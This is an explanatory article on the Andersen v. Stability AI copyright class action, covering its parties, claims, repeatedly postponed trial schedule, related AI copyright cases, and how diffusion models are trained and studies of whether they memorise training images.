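# The postponed jury trial in Andersen v. Stability AI

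## The lawsuit, its parties and where it stands

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is a copyright lawsuit in which eight visual artists are suing four companies that make or offer AI image generators, programs that turn a typed description into a picture. As of December 2026 the case has no trial date. The federal court in San Francisco had planned a jury trial for 8 September 2026, as JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, reported, and later for 5 April 2027, but neither date still stands. The next important decisions could come from a hearing on 29 September 2027, when the judge will consider whether the eight artists may sue on behalf of a far larger group and whether some or all of the dispute can end without a trial. *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), a PayAuthors news item on the order that set this timetable, reports that the judge added,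 "I do not expect to grant any further continuances" (postponements).

The artists filed the suit on 13 January 2023, about five months after the release of Stable Diffusion, the image generator at its centre. *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026), on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, calls it the very first copyright suit against generative AI companies and notes that it has moved slowly compared with the others. Whether it was the first depends on how one counts a suit over GitHub Copilot, a program that writes software code, which some of the same lawyers had filed in November 2022. PayAuthors uses a narrower, safer description, calling it the first copyright class action against image-generation companies.

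### The artists

Three artists began the case. One of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick (2023), introduced them in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* on the day of filing. Sarah Andersen draws the comic strip *Sarah's Scribbles*, Kelly McKernan is a painter in Nashville, and Karla Ortiz is an illustrator who has worked on films, television and video games. They sued for themselves and for a group that Butterick put at thousands, possibly millions, of fellow artists. This makes the suit a proposed class action, and the result will bind the other artists only if the judge certifies the class. The judge has not yet ruled on certification.

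In October 2023, Judge William Orrick, who presides over the case, dismissed most of the original claims but allowed the artists to rewrite them. Their amended complaint, filed in November, added Gerald Brom, Adam Ellis, Julia Kaye, Gregory Manchess, Grzegorz Rutkowski, Hawke Southworth and Jingna Zhang, bringing the number of plaintiffs to ten. It also added Runway as a fourth defendant. The complaint grew from 7 claims in 46 pages to 17 claims in 96, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Artist Sarah Anderson files first amended complaint in copyright suit* (2023). It dropped the allegation, prominent in the original January complaint, that Stable Diffusion was a "21st-century collage tool".

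Stability AI and DeviantArt argued that the judge had given the artists permission to fix their claims, but not to add plaintiffs. In the August 2024 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Orrick agreed that the artists should have asked first. But he let the new plaintiffs stay because he would have granted the request and the companies had already responded to the additions.

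By January 2026, the ten plaintiffs had become eight. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (Saveri, Botwinick, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026) lists Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Manchess, Brom, Zhang, Kaye and Ellis. It omits McKernan and Southworth without giving a reason. The same eight had filed a joint paper in April 2025, so the change may go back at least that far. Orrick's October 2023 ruling permanently dismissed both McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims, but Ortiz is still a plaintiff, so that ruling cannot be the whole explanation.

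### The four companies

Stable Diffusion connects all four defendants, though each had a different part in it.

Stability AI, a London company founded by Emad Mostaque, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under an open-source licence, which lets anyone download and run it. The company also sells access through a web application called DreamStudio. The artists allege that Stability AI trained versions of Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a public index of about five billion image web addresses with captions, and that it helped fund LAION, the German organisation behind the index. The defendants include two Stability companies, which say that the parent, Stability AI, Inc., is a holding company with no operations.

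The artists allege that Runway trained or helped train an earlier version, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They say Runway then gave the model away on popular coding websites and built Stable Diffusion into its commercial product, AI Magic Tools.

Midjourney, which David Holz founded in San Francisco in 2021, offers its generator through a web application and the chat platform Discord. The artists allege that it trained its own models on LAION-5B and a smaller collection, LAION-400M, and also built Stable Diffusion into its product. It is the only defendant that still faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Those claims concern its alleged use of artists' names and distinctive styles to promote the generator.

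Since 2000, DeviantArt has run a website where artists post their work. In his announcement, Butterick accused the company of betraying those artists by launching DreamUp, a paid application built on Stable Diffusion. The complaint that Orrick considered in 2024 did not allege that DeviantArt had trained any model. The company argued that if merely using Stable Diffusion were infringement, the millions of people who had downloaded such programs would also be liable. Orrick kept DeviantArt in the case because the artists had plausibly alleged that their works remain inside the model in some form. On that complaint, DeviantArt's liability depended on what the model contains, while the other three defendants could be liable for copying during training regardless of what the finished model contains. The difference may since have narrowed. In January 2026, the artists' lawyers told the court that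 another amended complaint would add evidence, found in the companies' own files, of more copying by both Midjourney and DeviantArt.

### What copyright forbids, and what fair use allows

Copyright gives the creator of an original work the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it into new works, distribute copies and show it in public. Anyone else who does any of these things without permission infringes, even by accident. Copyright protects a particular drawing or painting, but not its subject, idea or general style. A copy need not be exact to infringe, but it must be substantially similar to what is original in the work. The owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing over it, and both sides accept that the artists cannot recover for works they never registered.

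An image generator could infringe these rights at three stages. Its makers download pictures to train it, the finished model may retain some of those pictures, and a user may produce an image that closely resembles one of them. Proving copying at one stage does not prove it at the others, and much of the argument in *Andersen* is about the stages at which the artists can prove it.

Fair use is the main defence. US law permits some copying without a licence, for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research, and sometimes for new technology. Courts decide case by case, weighing four factors in the Copyright Act, and the party that did the copying must show that its use was fair. A company that wins on fair use owes nothing for the copying it covers, even if it copied entire works. In 2024 DeviantArt asked Orrick to find fair use straight away, but he refused because the answer depended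 on evidence about how the product works, which the court did not yet have. In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a separate suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing among other things that training was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

### What each side wants

The artists want money, including statutory damages, which a court can award within a range set by law without proof of actual loss. They also want an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct they complain of, and the destruction or other disposal of every copy the companies made or used unlawfully. They allege in their second amended complaint, quoted in MLex's *Artists file second amended US copyright complaint against Stability AI* (2024), that an image generator takes billions of works found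 online, separates them from their creators and "attaches a new price tag".

The companies deny that they owe anything and ask only for their legal fees and costs if they win. Stability AI explained its position most fully in a joint filing from October 2023, available as Justia's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023). It said that the model holds numbers describing relationships between concepts, not copies of particular images. It compared the artists' claim to accusing an art student of breaking the law by studying hundreds of paintings before making a new one.

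The comparison is fair about what the model learns, and the artists conceded in their first complaint that an output was unlikely to closely match any specific training image. It is a much weaker answer to the claim about training. LAION-5B contains only web addresses, so the artists say anyone who trains on it must first download copies of the pictures, which a student walking round a gallery does not do.

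### The stages of the case

A US federal civil case opens with a complaint, which sets out the facts the plaintiffs allege and the laws they say the defendants broke. The artists are now on their fourth version, from February 2026, which adds more proposed classes and covers more training data, according to MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026).

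Defendants usually respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes, without looking at evidence, that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible violation of the law. *Andersen* went through this twice, in October 2023, when most of the claims failed, and in August 2024, when the copyright claims against all four companies survived. The plaintiffs still have to prove those claims. After the second ruling, Butterick told readers in *The end of the beginning* that "it only means we get to start".

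Discovery began, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and data, answer written questions and produce witnesses for sworn questioning. In a case about AI training, this includes source code and enormous collections of images. The parties try to settle their disagreements about discovery and take the rest to Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros, a judicial officer who handles parts of the case for the district judge. The case came to Orrick because Stability AI declined to have a magistrate judge conduct all of it. In July 2025, according to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, the magistrate judge barred the artists' expert from seeing the companies' confidential information and source code, ruling that his own work made him a "functional competitor".

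The next step in the case is expert reports. Each side hires specialists, who set out their opinions in writing and then answer questions from the other side's lawyers. The opening reports are due on 8 December 2026.

After that the judge turns to class certification. The artists must show that the group's claims have enough in common to be decided together. The companies say they do not, because the differences between individual artists and works would outweigh the shared questions. If Orrick refuses to certify a class, the eight artists can continue with their own claims, but the companies would no longer face a group that the artists believe numbers in the millions.

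Summary judgment is a ruling by the judge, without a trial, on issues where the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. It can end a case or remove parts of it. In his 2024 order in *Andersen*, Orrick left several hard questions for this stage, when there would be evidence: whether the models contain the artists' works, whether fair use applies, and whether consumers would think the artists had endorsed Midjourney. In 2023 the artists proposed separate hearings, with certification first and summary judgment some months later. Under the current schedule, the judge will hear both on 29 September 2027.

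Any claims that survive would go to a jury. The jurors would decide the disputed facts and could award damages if they found for the artists, while the judge would decide whether to grant an injunction. The losing side could then appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Appeals normally wait for a final judgment, but a party that loses on class certification can ask the appeals court to review that decision immediately. Such a request could delay the trial even if Orrick rules soon after the hearing.

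## How the trial was moved to April 2027 and then left without a date

The court has changed the timetable in *Andersen* at least four times: in late 2024, in the spring or early summer of 2025, in February 2026 and on 28 September 2026. The late-2024 change moved the trial from September 2026 to April 2027. The artists asked for both 2026 orders, one of which removed the trial date.

The current dates below come from PayAuthors' account of the September order.

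| Step | Earlier dates | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Opening expert reports | 9 October 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Responsive expert reports | unknown | 25 January 2027 |
| Reply expert reports | unknown | 11 March 2027 |
| End of expert discovery | unknown | 12 April 2027 |
| Motions for class certification and summary judgment | unknown | 17 June 2027 |
| Briefs opposing those motions | unknown | 29 July 2027 |
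| Reply briefs | unknown | 3 September 2027 |
| Hearing on both motions | 4 November 2026, then 17 February 2027 | 29 September 2027 |
| Jury trial | 8 September 2026, then 5 April 2027 | none |

### The move to April 2027

A JIPEL article about Orrick's August 2024 ruling gave the trial date as 8 September 2026, but that date was no longer current in 2025 or 2026. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* of January 2026, the two sides told the judge that trial would start at 8:30 a.m. on 5 April 2027, and they cited ECF No. 240 as the order setting that date.

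The order that moved the trial must date from between 21 October and 10 December 2024, nearly two years before the jury was first due to sit. ECF numbers run in sequence as filings reach the court's electronic docket, and the order's number falls between No. 234, which Midjourney filed on 21 October, and No. 252, the parties' joint report of 10 December. The reason for the move is unclear.

Between late April and late June 2025, another order, No. 282, changed the timetable. It seems not to have changed the trial date, since in January 2026 the parties still cited No. 240 for the April 2027 date. At that point, fact discovery, the part that does not involve experts, was to close on 13 March 2026, and the hearing on class certification and summary judgment was set for 4 November. The artists expected the trial to last 14 days, while the companies thought it was too early to estimate.

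### What counts as good cause

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge change a timetable only for "good cause". The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Orrick, explained the test in 1992 in *Johnson v. Mammoth Recreations*. The judge looks mainly at how diligently the party asking for more time has worked. A party has good cause if it could not have met the deadline despite its diligence, but the judge should normally refuse more time to a party that was not diligent. Harm to the other side can be an extra reason to refuse.

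Judge Eumi Lee applied this test in August 2025 to a very similar request, in a proposed class action by authors and visual artists over Google's AI training. Sarah Andersen and Jingna Zhang are involved in that case too. The plaintiffs wanted three more months to prepare their motion for class certification. In the *Order Amending Case Schedule* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lee found that eight months would have been enough if they had concentrated on the right evidence instead of spending time on a defective class definition and overly broad demands for evidence. She wrote that "more discovery litigation is not good cause" for an extension.

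Lee still gave the plaintiffs 45 days, because she accepted that they needed time to study Google's training data, which they had apparently first accessed in early July. She also criticised Google for being "somewhat intransigent" about handing over evidence. So a party with a mixed record can still get part of what it asks for, and at least one judge in this district has accepted late access to training data as a reason for more time.

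### The artists' reasons and the companies' reply

In January 2026 the artists told Orrick that they would seek a new schedule. They had a new version of their complaint to file and were struggling to find a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify. They also said that discovery was moving too slowly for a case with such complex and novel technical issues. They proposed a four-month extension to the companies.

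According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the artists said they received many of the company documents used in the new complaint only on the deadline for handing over most of the evidence. If so, they could hardly have included that material in an earlier complaint.

The artists needed a new expert because the magistrate judge had barred the one they chose in July 2025. But they told the companies they wanted more time only about six months after that decision, and a judge applying the diligence test would want to know how they had spent those months.

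The complaint about pace was partly about the state of Stability AI's training data. The company had given the artists access to about 100 terabytes, in more than 260,000 files or other stored objects, with no index. Stability AI replied that it kept the data this way in the ordinary course of business, and it declined to supply the guide that the artists said it used to navigate the data. The Google plaintiffs got their 45 days because of a similar difficulty.

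The companies called the request "improper, untimely, and unnecessary". They said they first heard of it on a call on 12 January 2026, the day before the joint statement went to the judge, and that any slow progress was "due to Plaintiffs' delay alone".

Runway gave the most detailed account. It had answered the artists' second set of document requests on 25 September 2025 and their third on 3 November, but the artists waited until 1 December to discuss them. Runway's lawyers set aside an hour for each of two video meetings, but they said the artists' lawyers refused to discuss the substance of the requests. Runway also said the artists had ignored several requests for dates when they could testify under oath. The artists rejected these accounts and said they were managing discovery against four defendants at once.

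The companies' claim that the artists alone were to blame is overstated. DeviantArt was still reviewing documents from four more people's files after a 12 December court order, and Midjourney was still producing documents in response to three sets of requests. But Runway gave specific dates, and the artists responded to them only in general terms. Two months before fact discovery was due to close, the artists had also not yet offered dates for their own testimony.

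Orrick granted most of the request in February, moving the deadlines by about three months and the hearing to 17 February 2027, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. He had to find good cause to do so, but he could have found it without accepting all three of the artists' reasons or thinking the companies' complaints were wrong.

### When the April 2027 date disappeared

The April 2027 trial date was still in place when the parties filed their joint statement on 13 January 2026. The case had no trial date after the order of 28 September 2026. It is unclear which of that year's two scheduling orders removed the April date.

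The February order may have removed the April 2027 trial date. It put the hearing less than seven weeks before the trial, down from five months in the earlier schedule. In that time Orrick would have had to decide whether to certify a class and whether any claims could end without a trial, and the parties would have had to prepare for whatever remained. But reports of the order mention only the new hearing date, so he may have left the trial date in place. If he did, the September order made it impossible to keep, because under the present schedule the two sides will finish questioning each other's experts on 12 April 2027, a week after the trial was supposed to begin.

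The September order moved the hearing from 17 February to 29 September 2027, a delay of more than seven months if February was still the scheduled date. But PayAuthors and ChatGPT Is Eating the World both describe the extension as about three months, and the opening expert reports moved by only two months.

An order between February and September that moved the hearing part of the way would explain the difference. But PayAuthors counts only two extensions in 2026, and the posts about *Andersen* on ChatGPT Is Eating the World report only disputes over evidence between the February and September orders. The blog's dates are not always current, however. On 24 March, in *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), it still listed the *Andersen* hearing for 4 November 2026, although it had already reported the change. By 27 April, in *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v.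 Anthropic I 90 days* (2026), it had the February 2027 date.

The dates give some support to the idea that an order is missing. The old deadline for opening expert reports, 9 October 2026, fell 131 days before the February hearing. The new schedule allows 104 days from the filing of the motions to the hearing. With the same 104 days set aside, the old schedule would have left less than four weeks for the remaining work with experts.

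A quicker schedule is possible. In the book authors' case against Meta, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) lists opening expert reports on 18 September 2026 and a summary judgment hearing 160 days later. So the October and February dates in *Andersen* may have belonged to a single tight schedule, which Orrick then loosened in September, or they may have come from different orders. The reason for the seven-month move is unknown.

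### How firm the September 2027 hearing is

Orrick granted the September extension over Stability AI's opposition but said he did not expect to allow further postponements. The parties may not change the dates for the opening expert reports, the replies or the hearing, even if they agree to, but they may move the other dates by agreement.

On 6 October 2026, eight days after the order, the judge refused a joint request for still more time on contention interrogatories, written questions that require a party to explain the basis for its claims or defences. The refusal is stronger evidence than his earlier warning that he is unwilling to allow more delay. In the warning he said only that he "does not expect" to postpone a hearing, which left him room to change his mind.

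Fact discovery was once due to end on 13 March 2026, but in November 2026 the magistrate judge was still ordering the artists to list, source by source, what they had earned from art since January 2020.

A trial before 2028 now looks very unlikely. ChatGPT Is Eating the World expects no summary judgment ruling before the end of 2027. In two earlier AI cases brought by book authors, against Anthropic and Meta, judges ruled on fair use within eight weeks of the hearing, but Orrick will also have to decide class certification. If he again leaves five months between the hearing and the trial, as the schedule did before February 2026, the trial would begin around the end of February 2028.

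### Whether *Andersen* could still be the first trial

If the April 2027 date had held, *Andersen* would have had a good chance of being the first American jury trial over how a company built a generative AI model. It now has little chance of being first, as the schedules of four other cases show. Those schedules also show how often such dates change.

| Case | What it concerns | Trial date | Known changes |
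|---|---|---|---|
| *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta* | pirated books | 3 May 2027 | brought forward from 24 May 2027 |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | photographs used to train an image generator | 18 January 2028 | none reported |
| Google AI litigation | books and visual art, proposed class action | last reported as 19 January 2027, with the schedule later on hold | moved from 14 September 2026 |
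| *Disney v. Midjourney* | film studios' characters and an image generator | none reported | the sides proposed rival schedules |

The earliest firm trial date is in *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta*, a publisher's suit in the same federal district. Judge Vince Chhabria moved that trial up three weeks, to May 3, because Meta's lead trial lawyer had another trial in June. PayAuthors reported in *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) that he told her to ask the other court to move its trial if she still needed more time, and that if it refused, "this case is going to trial on May 3".

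If Entrepreneur Media settled, the trial date would pass to the next of the individual cases against Meta, so a trial could still take place then. The bigger risk to a trial on that date is a hearing on 25 February 2027 on motions that could decide claims without one.

This trial does not concern image generators. PayAuthors describes it as a trial about book piracy, so it may have more to do with how Meta obtained the books than with whether a company may train on them. Whether it would count as the first trial "over AI training" depends on how broadly that phrase is read.

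The main rival for those is *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its models. It sued in San Francisco's federal court in August 2025, about two and a half years after the artists did, but its case is now further along.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) set a 14-day jury trial in Getty's suit against Stability AI to begin on 18 January 2028. The last day for hearing motions that could end the case is 13 July 2027, eleven weeks before the *Andersen* hearing. The parties may not change the schedule by agreement, and Judge Trina Thompson will change it only for good cause. She let most of Getty's claims go ahead in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

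Getty's case is also simpler to bring to trial because Getty is suing for itself, so Thompson does not have to decide whether it can represent millions of other people. If both cases keep to their present timetables, Getty's is much more likely to be the first American jury trial over an image generator. Getty had also sued Stability AI in London, where the case was only 27 working days from trial in spring 2025, as Smith (2025) noted in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a ruling on Getty's late changes to its case.

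The trial in the Google litigation was also postponed as that class action stalled. *Scheduling order out for In re Google Generative AI Litigation* (2024), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the first jury trial date as 14 September 2026, within a week of the original date in *Andersen*. After Lee's August 2025 extension, the trial moved to 19 January 2027, according to the blog's *Amended scheduling order in In re Google Gen AI Litigation*.

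Lee heard argument on class certification on 20 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that she questioned whether it would be practical, or even possible, to group the claims of thousands of authors and artists into classes. By late April the rest of the schedule was on hold until she ruled.

She had still not ruled in mid-October, when the parties were arguing over whether seven textbook authors could join the case. The hearing on that request is on 6 January 2027, less than two weeks before the last reported trial date, as PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) notes. A January trial is therefore not realistic. The case includes visual artists, though, so it could still reach a jury before *Andersen* and become the first class action of its kind to do so.

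*Disney v. Midjourney* is the hardest case to place in time. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and the court later joined their case with one by Warner Bros. PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* shows that the cases will stay joined through any trial. In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the studios proposed 21 December 2026 as the last day for filing motions, while Midjourney proposed 29 March 2027. Midjourney argued that it needed more time to collect the studios' evidence because it had only a few dozen employees and faced three enormous companies. Neither side's timetable in that report included a trial date.

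Either proposal would have put the studios' case ahead of *Andersen*, where the main motions are not due until June 2027. But the studios' case may be running late too. The studios had wanted ordinary discovery to end on 17 August 2026. Six weeks after that date, a magistrate judge had only just approved the procedure for Midjourney to copy its training data into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

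A trial date on any of these calendars is also a poor predictor of whether a jury will hear the case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors, the two sides settled in August 2025 with a trial already scheduled. Alsup (2025), the judge in that case, kept the trial date in case the deal fell through. The deal held, and no jury heard the authors' claims.

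## How image generators are trained and what they retain of the images

Much in *Andersen* will depend on what happens to a picture when a company trains an image generator on it, whether a judge or a jury decides the case. Stable Diffusion is the best-documented example because its developers published the method, the data sources and the model. It is a diffusion model, a program that learns to remove noise from pictures and then makes new ones starting from noise. Midjourney keeps its training data and models private, so outsiders can only test the images it produces.

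### From a web page to the training computer

Suppose an artist posts a painting of a fox on a website. The page's code gives the image file's address and often a short description, mainly for people who cannot see the picture. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, saves a record of the page.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION built its index from such records. LAION extracted image addresses and descriptions, downloaded the pictures and used CLIP, an OpenAI program, to score how well each description fitted its picture. About 90% of the original 50 billion pairs failed this test or an earlier one, which left 5.85 billion. LAION therefore had to copy the fox once to decide whether to list it. The published entry holds the picture's address, caption, dimensions and scores, but not the picture itself. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended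 that people use the index in its current form only for academic research.

A company that trains on the fox picture must download it again, and that file is the clearest of the training copies. But an entry in LAION-5B does not prove that a particular model was trained on the picture. The first stage of training for Stable Diffusion v1-1 drew on the 2.32 billion pictures with English captions. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by CompVis, the research group that developed the model, lists 237,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each for that stage. That is about 485 million pictures, counting repeats, or enough to cover about a fifth of the captioned pictures at most. Later stages used smaller selections, filtered for high resolution or for a high score from a program that estimates how attractive a picture is. A polished digital painting was more likely to be selected than a random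 snapshot, and was probably used more than once.

### What the network learns from one picture

The training program crops the picture of the fox to a square. In the later stages of training the square was 512 pixels wide, which is 786,432 numbers at three colour values per pixel. An encoder network then compresses the picture into a "latent code" of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384, numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this step to save computing power. The code leaves out fine detail that people barely notice, and a matching decoder can turn it back into a close likeness of the original. In practical terms, the code is therefore another copy of the fox, though it is imperfect and can't be viewed directly.

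Next the program adds random noise to the code:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the fox's clean code, $\varepsilon$ is a set of random numbers of the same size, and $z_t$ is the noisy result. The step number $t$ sets the amount of noise through $a_t$, which falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise) as $t$ rises. At a low $t$ the noisy code still holds most of the fox, so it too is a degraded copy, but at the highest values of $t$ almost nothing of the fox is left.

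The main network receives the noisy code, the step number and the caption, and it has to predict the noise. Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

- $L$ is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
- $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the program really added.
- $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ is the network's prediction of that noise.
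- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour.
- $z_t$ and $t$ are the noisy code and the step number, as before.
- $c$ is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into numbers.
- The double bars with the two 2s mean: subtract the prediction from the true noise, square each difference and add up the squares.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the training pictures and captions, random noise and step numbers.

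If one number in the true noise is 0.8 and the network predicts 0.5, that number adds 0.09 to the error. The program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Stable Diffusion's weights changed once for each batch of 2,048 pictures, so any single use of the fox picture had only a slight influence.

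The program can discard the downloaded file and its code after training, but their effect on the weights remains. The artists' model theory raises the question of whether that effect can itself amount to a copy. The training objective doesn't require the network to store pictures, but it doesn't prevent this either, and learning a particular picture in detail is one way for the network to predict the noise in it.

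### How a prompt becomes a new picture

When a user types "a fox in the snow", the program converts the words into numbers and fills a latent code with random noise. The network predicts the noise and the program removes some of it, typically repeating this about 50 times. The decoder then turns the finished code into pixels. The program never looks up a training picture, and a download of Stable Diffusion includes weights but no image files.

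Most generators run the network twice in each cycle, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}})$$

The two terms on the right are the predictions without and with the prompt, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the prediction the program uses, and $w$ is a strength setting, often 7.5. Combining the two predictions this way makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

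Different random noise normally produces a different fox. If the network has memorised a picture, though, the matching caption can produce nearly the same image every time. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains mathematically one way this happens. If the predictions with and without the prompt both lead accurately enough to the same training picture, their combination leads there too. When the two predictions agree, the difference between them is zero, so multiplying it by $w$ in the formula has no effect.

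### Why the size of the file does not settle the matter

A common argument that a model does not contain its training pictures is that its file is far too small to hold them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights, which take up 3.56 gigabytes at four bytes each. Dividing that by the 2.32 billion pictures in the English part of LAION-5B gives about 1.5 bytes per picture, or about half the three bytes needed for a single uncompressed colour pixel.

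The average depends on which pictures one counts. The best-known study of memorisation, discussed below, puts the training set at 160 million pictures, which would raise the average to 22 bytes, or about seven pixels. A Stability AI speaker on the podcast swyx backup pod said, in round figures, that 100,000 gigabytes of pictures and captions, covering 2 billion images, had become a 2-gigabyte file. That is one byte per picture, down from about 50,000. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the model as a file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes".

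On any of these figures, the model cannot hold most of its training pictures in recognisable detail. But the figures are averages, and the space may be divided unevenly. At two bytes per number, the latent code of one picture takes 32,768 bytes. Codes for 109 pictures, the number found to be copied in that study, would take about 3.6 megabytes, or a thousandth of the file, so storing them would hardly change the average space left for each of the others.

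This is only an illustration, since a network does not keep each picture in its own place. The same weights can serve many pictures, and features that pictures share need not be stored repeatedly. By this arithmetic, a model could still easily store a few of the billions of pictures it was trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) similarly argues, mainly about text, that models memorise only some of their training data and do not compress all of it in the same way. It cites estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but those percentages should not be applied to pictures.

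### What the early experiments found

Researchers usually look for a memorised picture by trying to make the model reproduce it, which they call extraction. A successful extraction is strong evidence of memorisation, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains, in discussing text models, that some memorised data cannot be extracted.

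*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), usually cited as Carlini et al., reports the best-known experiment. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version Stability AI recommended at the public release. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Each generated image starts from different random noise, so the results for a caption should differ. The researchers therefore looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 results were nearly identical, and compared those results with the training images.

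Ninety-four pictures met a strict numerical test for a near-copy. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109, although the paper lists only 13 additions, which would make 107. Even among the captions most likely to produce a copy, only about one in 3,200 did.

These results are weak evidence about whether image generators retain the work of illustrators and painters. Photographs of recognisable people made up 58% of the extracted pictures, products for sale 17%, logos or posters 14%, and other art and graphics about a tenth. Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the training set, without searching for duplicates, and recovered none. They found that 35% of the extracted pictures carried an explicit notice restricting their use, so the copying was not limited to material that anyone may reuse.

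In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used a looser definition of copying, which included any object or background that reappeared almost unchanged, even if the rest of the image was new. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 9,000 random captions in a set of 12 million training pictures, then searched that set for matches. About 170 images, or 1.88%, scored above the level at which they saw a significant amount of copying.

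None of the 9,000 generated images matched the picture that its caption came from. But some phrases led the model to reproduce parts of other pictures. For example, when a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", the same sofa from the training data appeared about a fifth of the time. In a separate test with the names of paintings and about 20 artists, the model often reproduced famous paintings, with varying accuracy. In other cases it copied the style more than the content.

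The 1.88% could be too low, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data. It could also be too high as an estimate for ordinary users, whose prompts are not captions from the training set. It is not directly comparable with the one in 3,200 that Nasr and colleagues found, because their test for a near-copy would not count a reused sofa.

Both papers also include results for models not at issue in *Andersen*. Nasr and colleagues extracted 23 pictures from Imagen, a Google model, using only 1,000 captions, and also extracted three of the 500 most unusual pictures they tried. Somepalli and colleagues saw no significant copying by a model similar in design to Stable Diffusion but trained on ImageNet, a large research collection of labelled photographs. A diffusion model can therefore copy more than Stable Diffusion does, or apparently copy almost nothing.

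### Copies by the defendants' own models

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes a way to find memorised pictures with less computation. It relies on the fact that a memorised picture often appears clearly after a single denoising step, when other pictures are still a blur. The paper also identifies "template" copies, which earlier searches had tended to miss. In these, most of the picture is the same but one area varies, as when a shop uses one photograph of a room to advertise carpets in many colours.

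| Model | Exact copies of the caption's own picture | Exact copies of another picture | Template copies | Whose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 37 | 45 | released by Stability AI |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Stability AI |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | Midjourney |
| RealisticVision | 90 | 15 | 32 | a community adaptation of Stable Diffusion 1 |

The Midjourney row matters because the company's training data was secret. Webster had to enter prompts by hand and tried only about 100, but 15 produced copies. The prompts were already known to make Stable Diffusion copy, so the result can't be used to estimate how often Midjourney copies in normal use. It does suggest that the two models learned from some of the same pictures, but it doesn't show whether Midjourney v4 contained any of Stable Diffusion or had only been trained on overlapping data.

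RealisticVision's makers trained Stable Diffusion's weights further, and the copying remained. DeviantArt's DreamUp is also built on Stable Diffusion, but none of these experiments tested it.

The most careful recent count of copied images is Majhi and Bagchi's *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026). They objected that earlier studies called an image a copy if it reached a certain similarity score, without checking how often a picture the model had not memorised would reach it too. Some resemblance is expected because the caption used to generate an image also describes the training picture. They therefore compared suspected copies with results from 300 other training captions, and set the test so that on average no more than 5% of the pictures it flagged would be false alarms.

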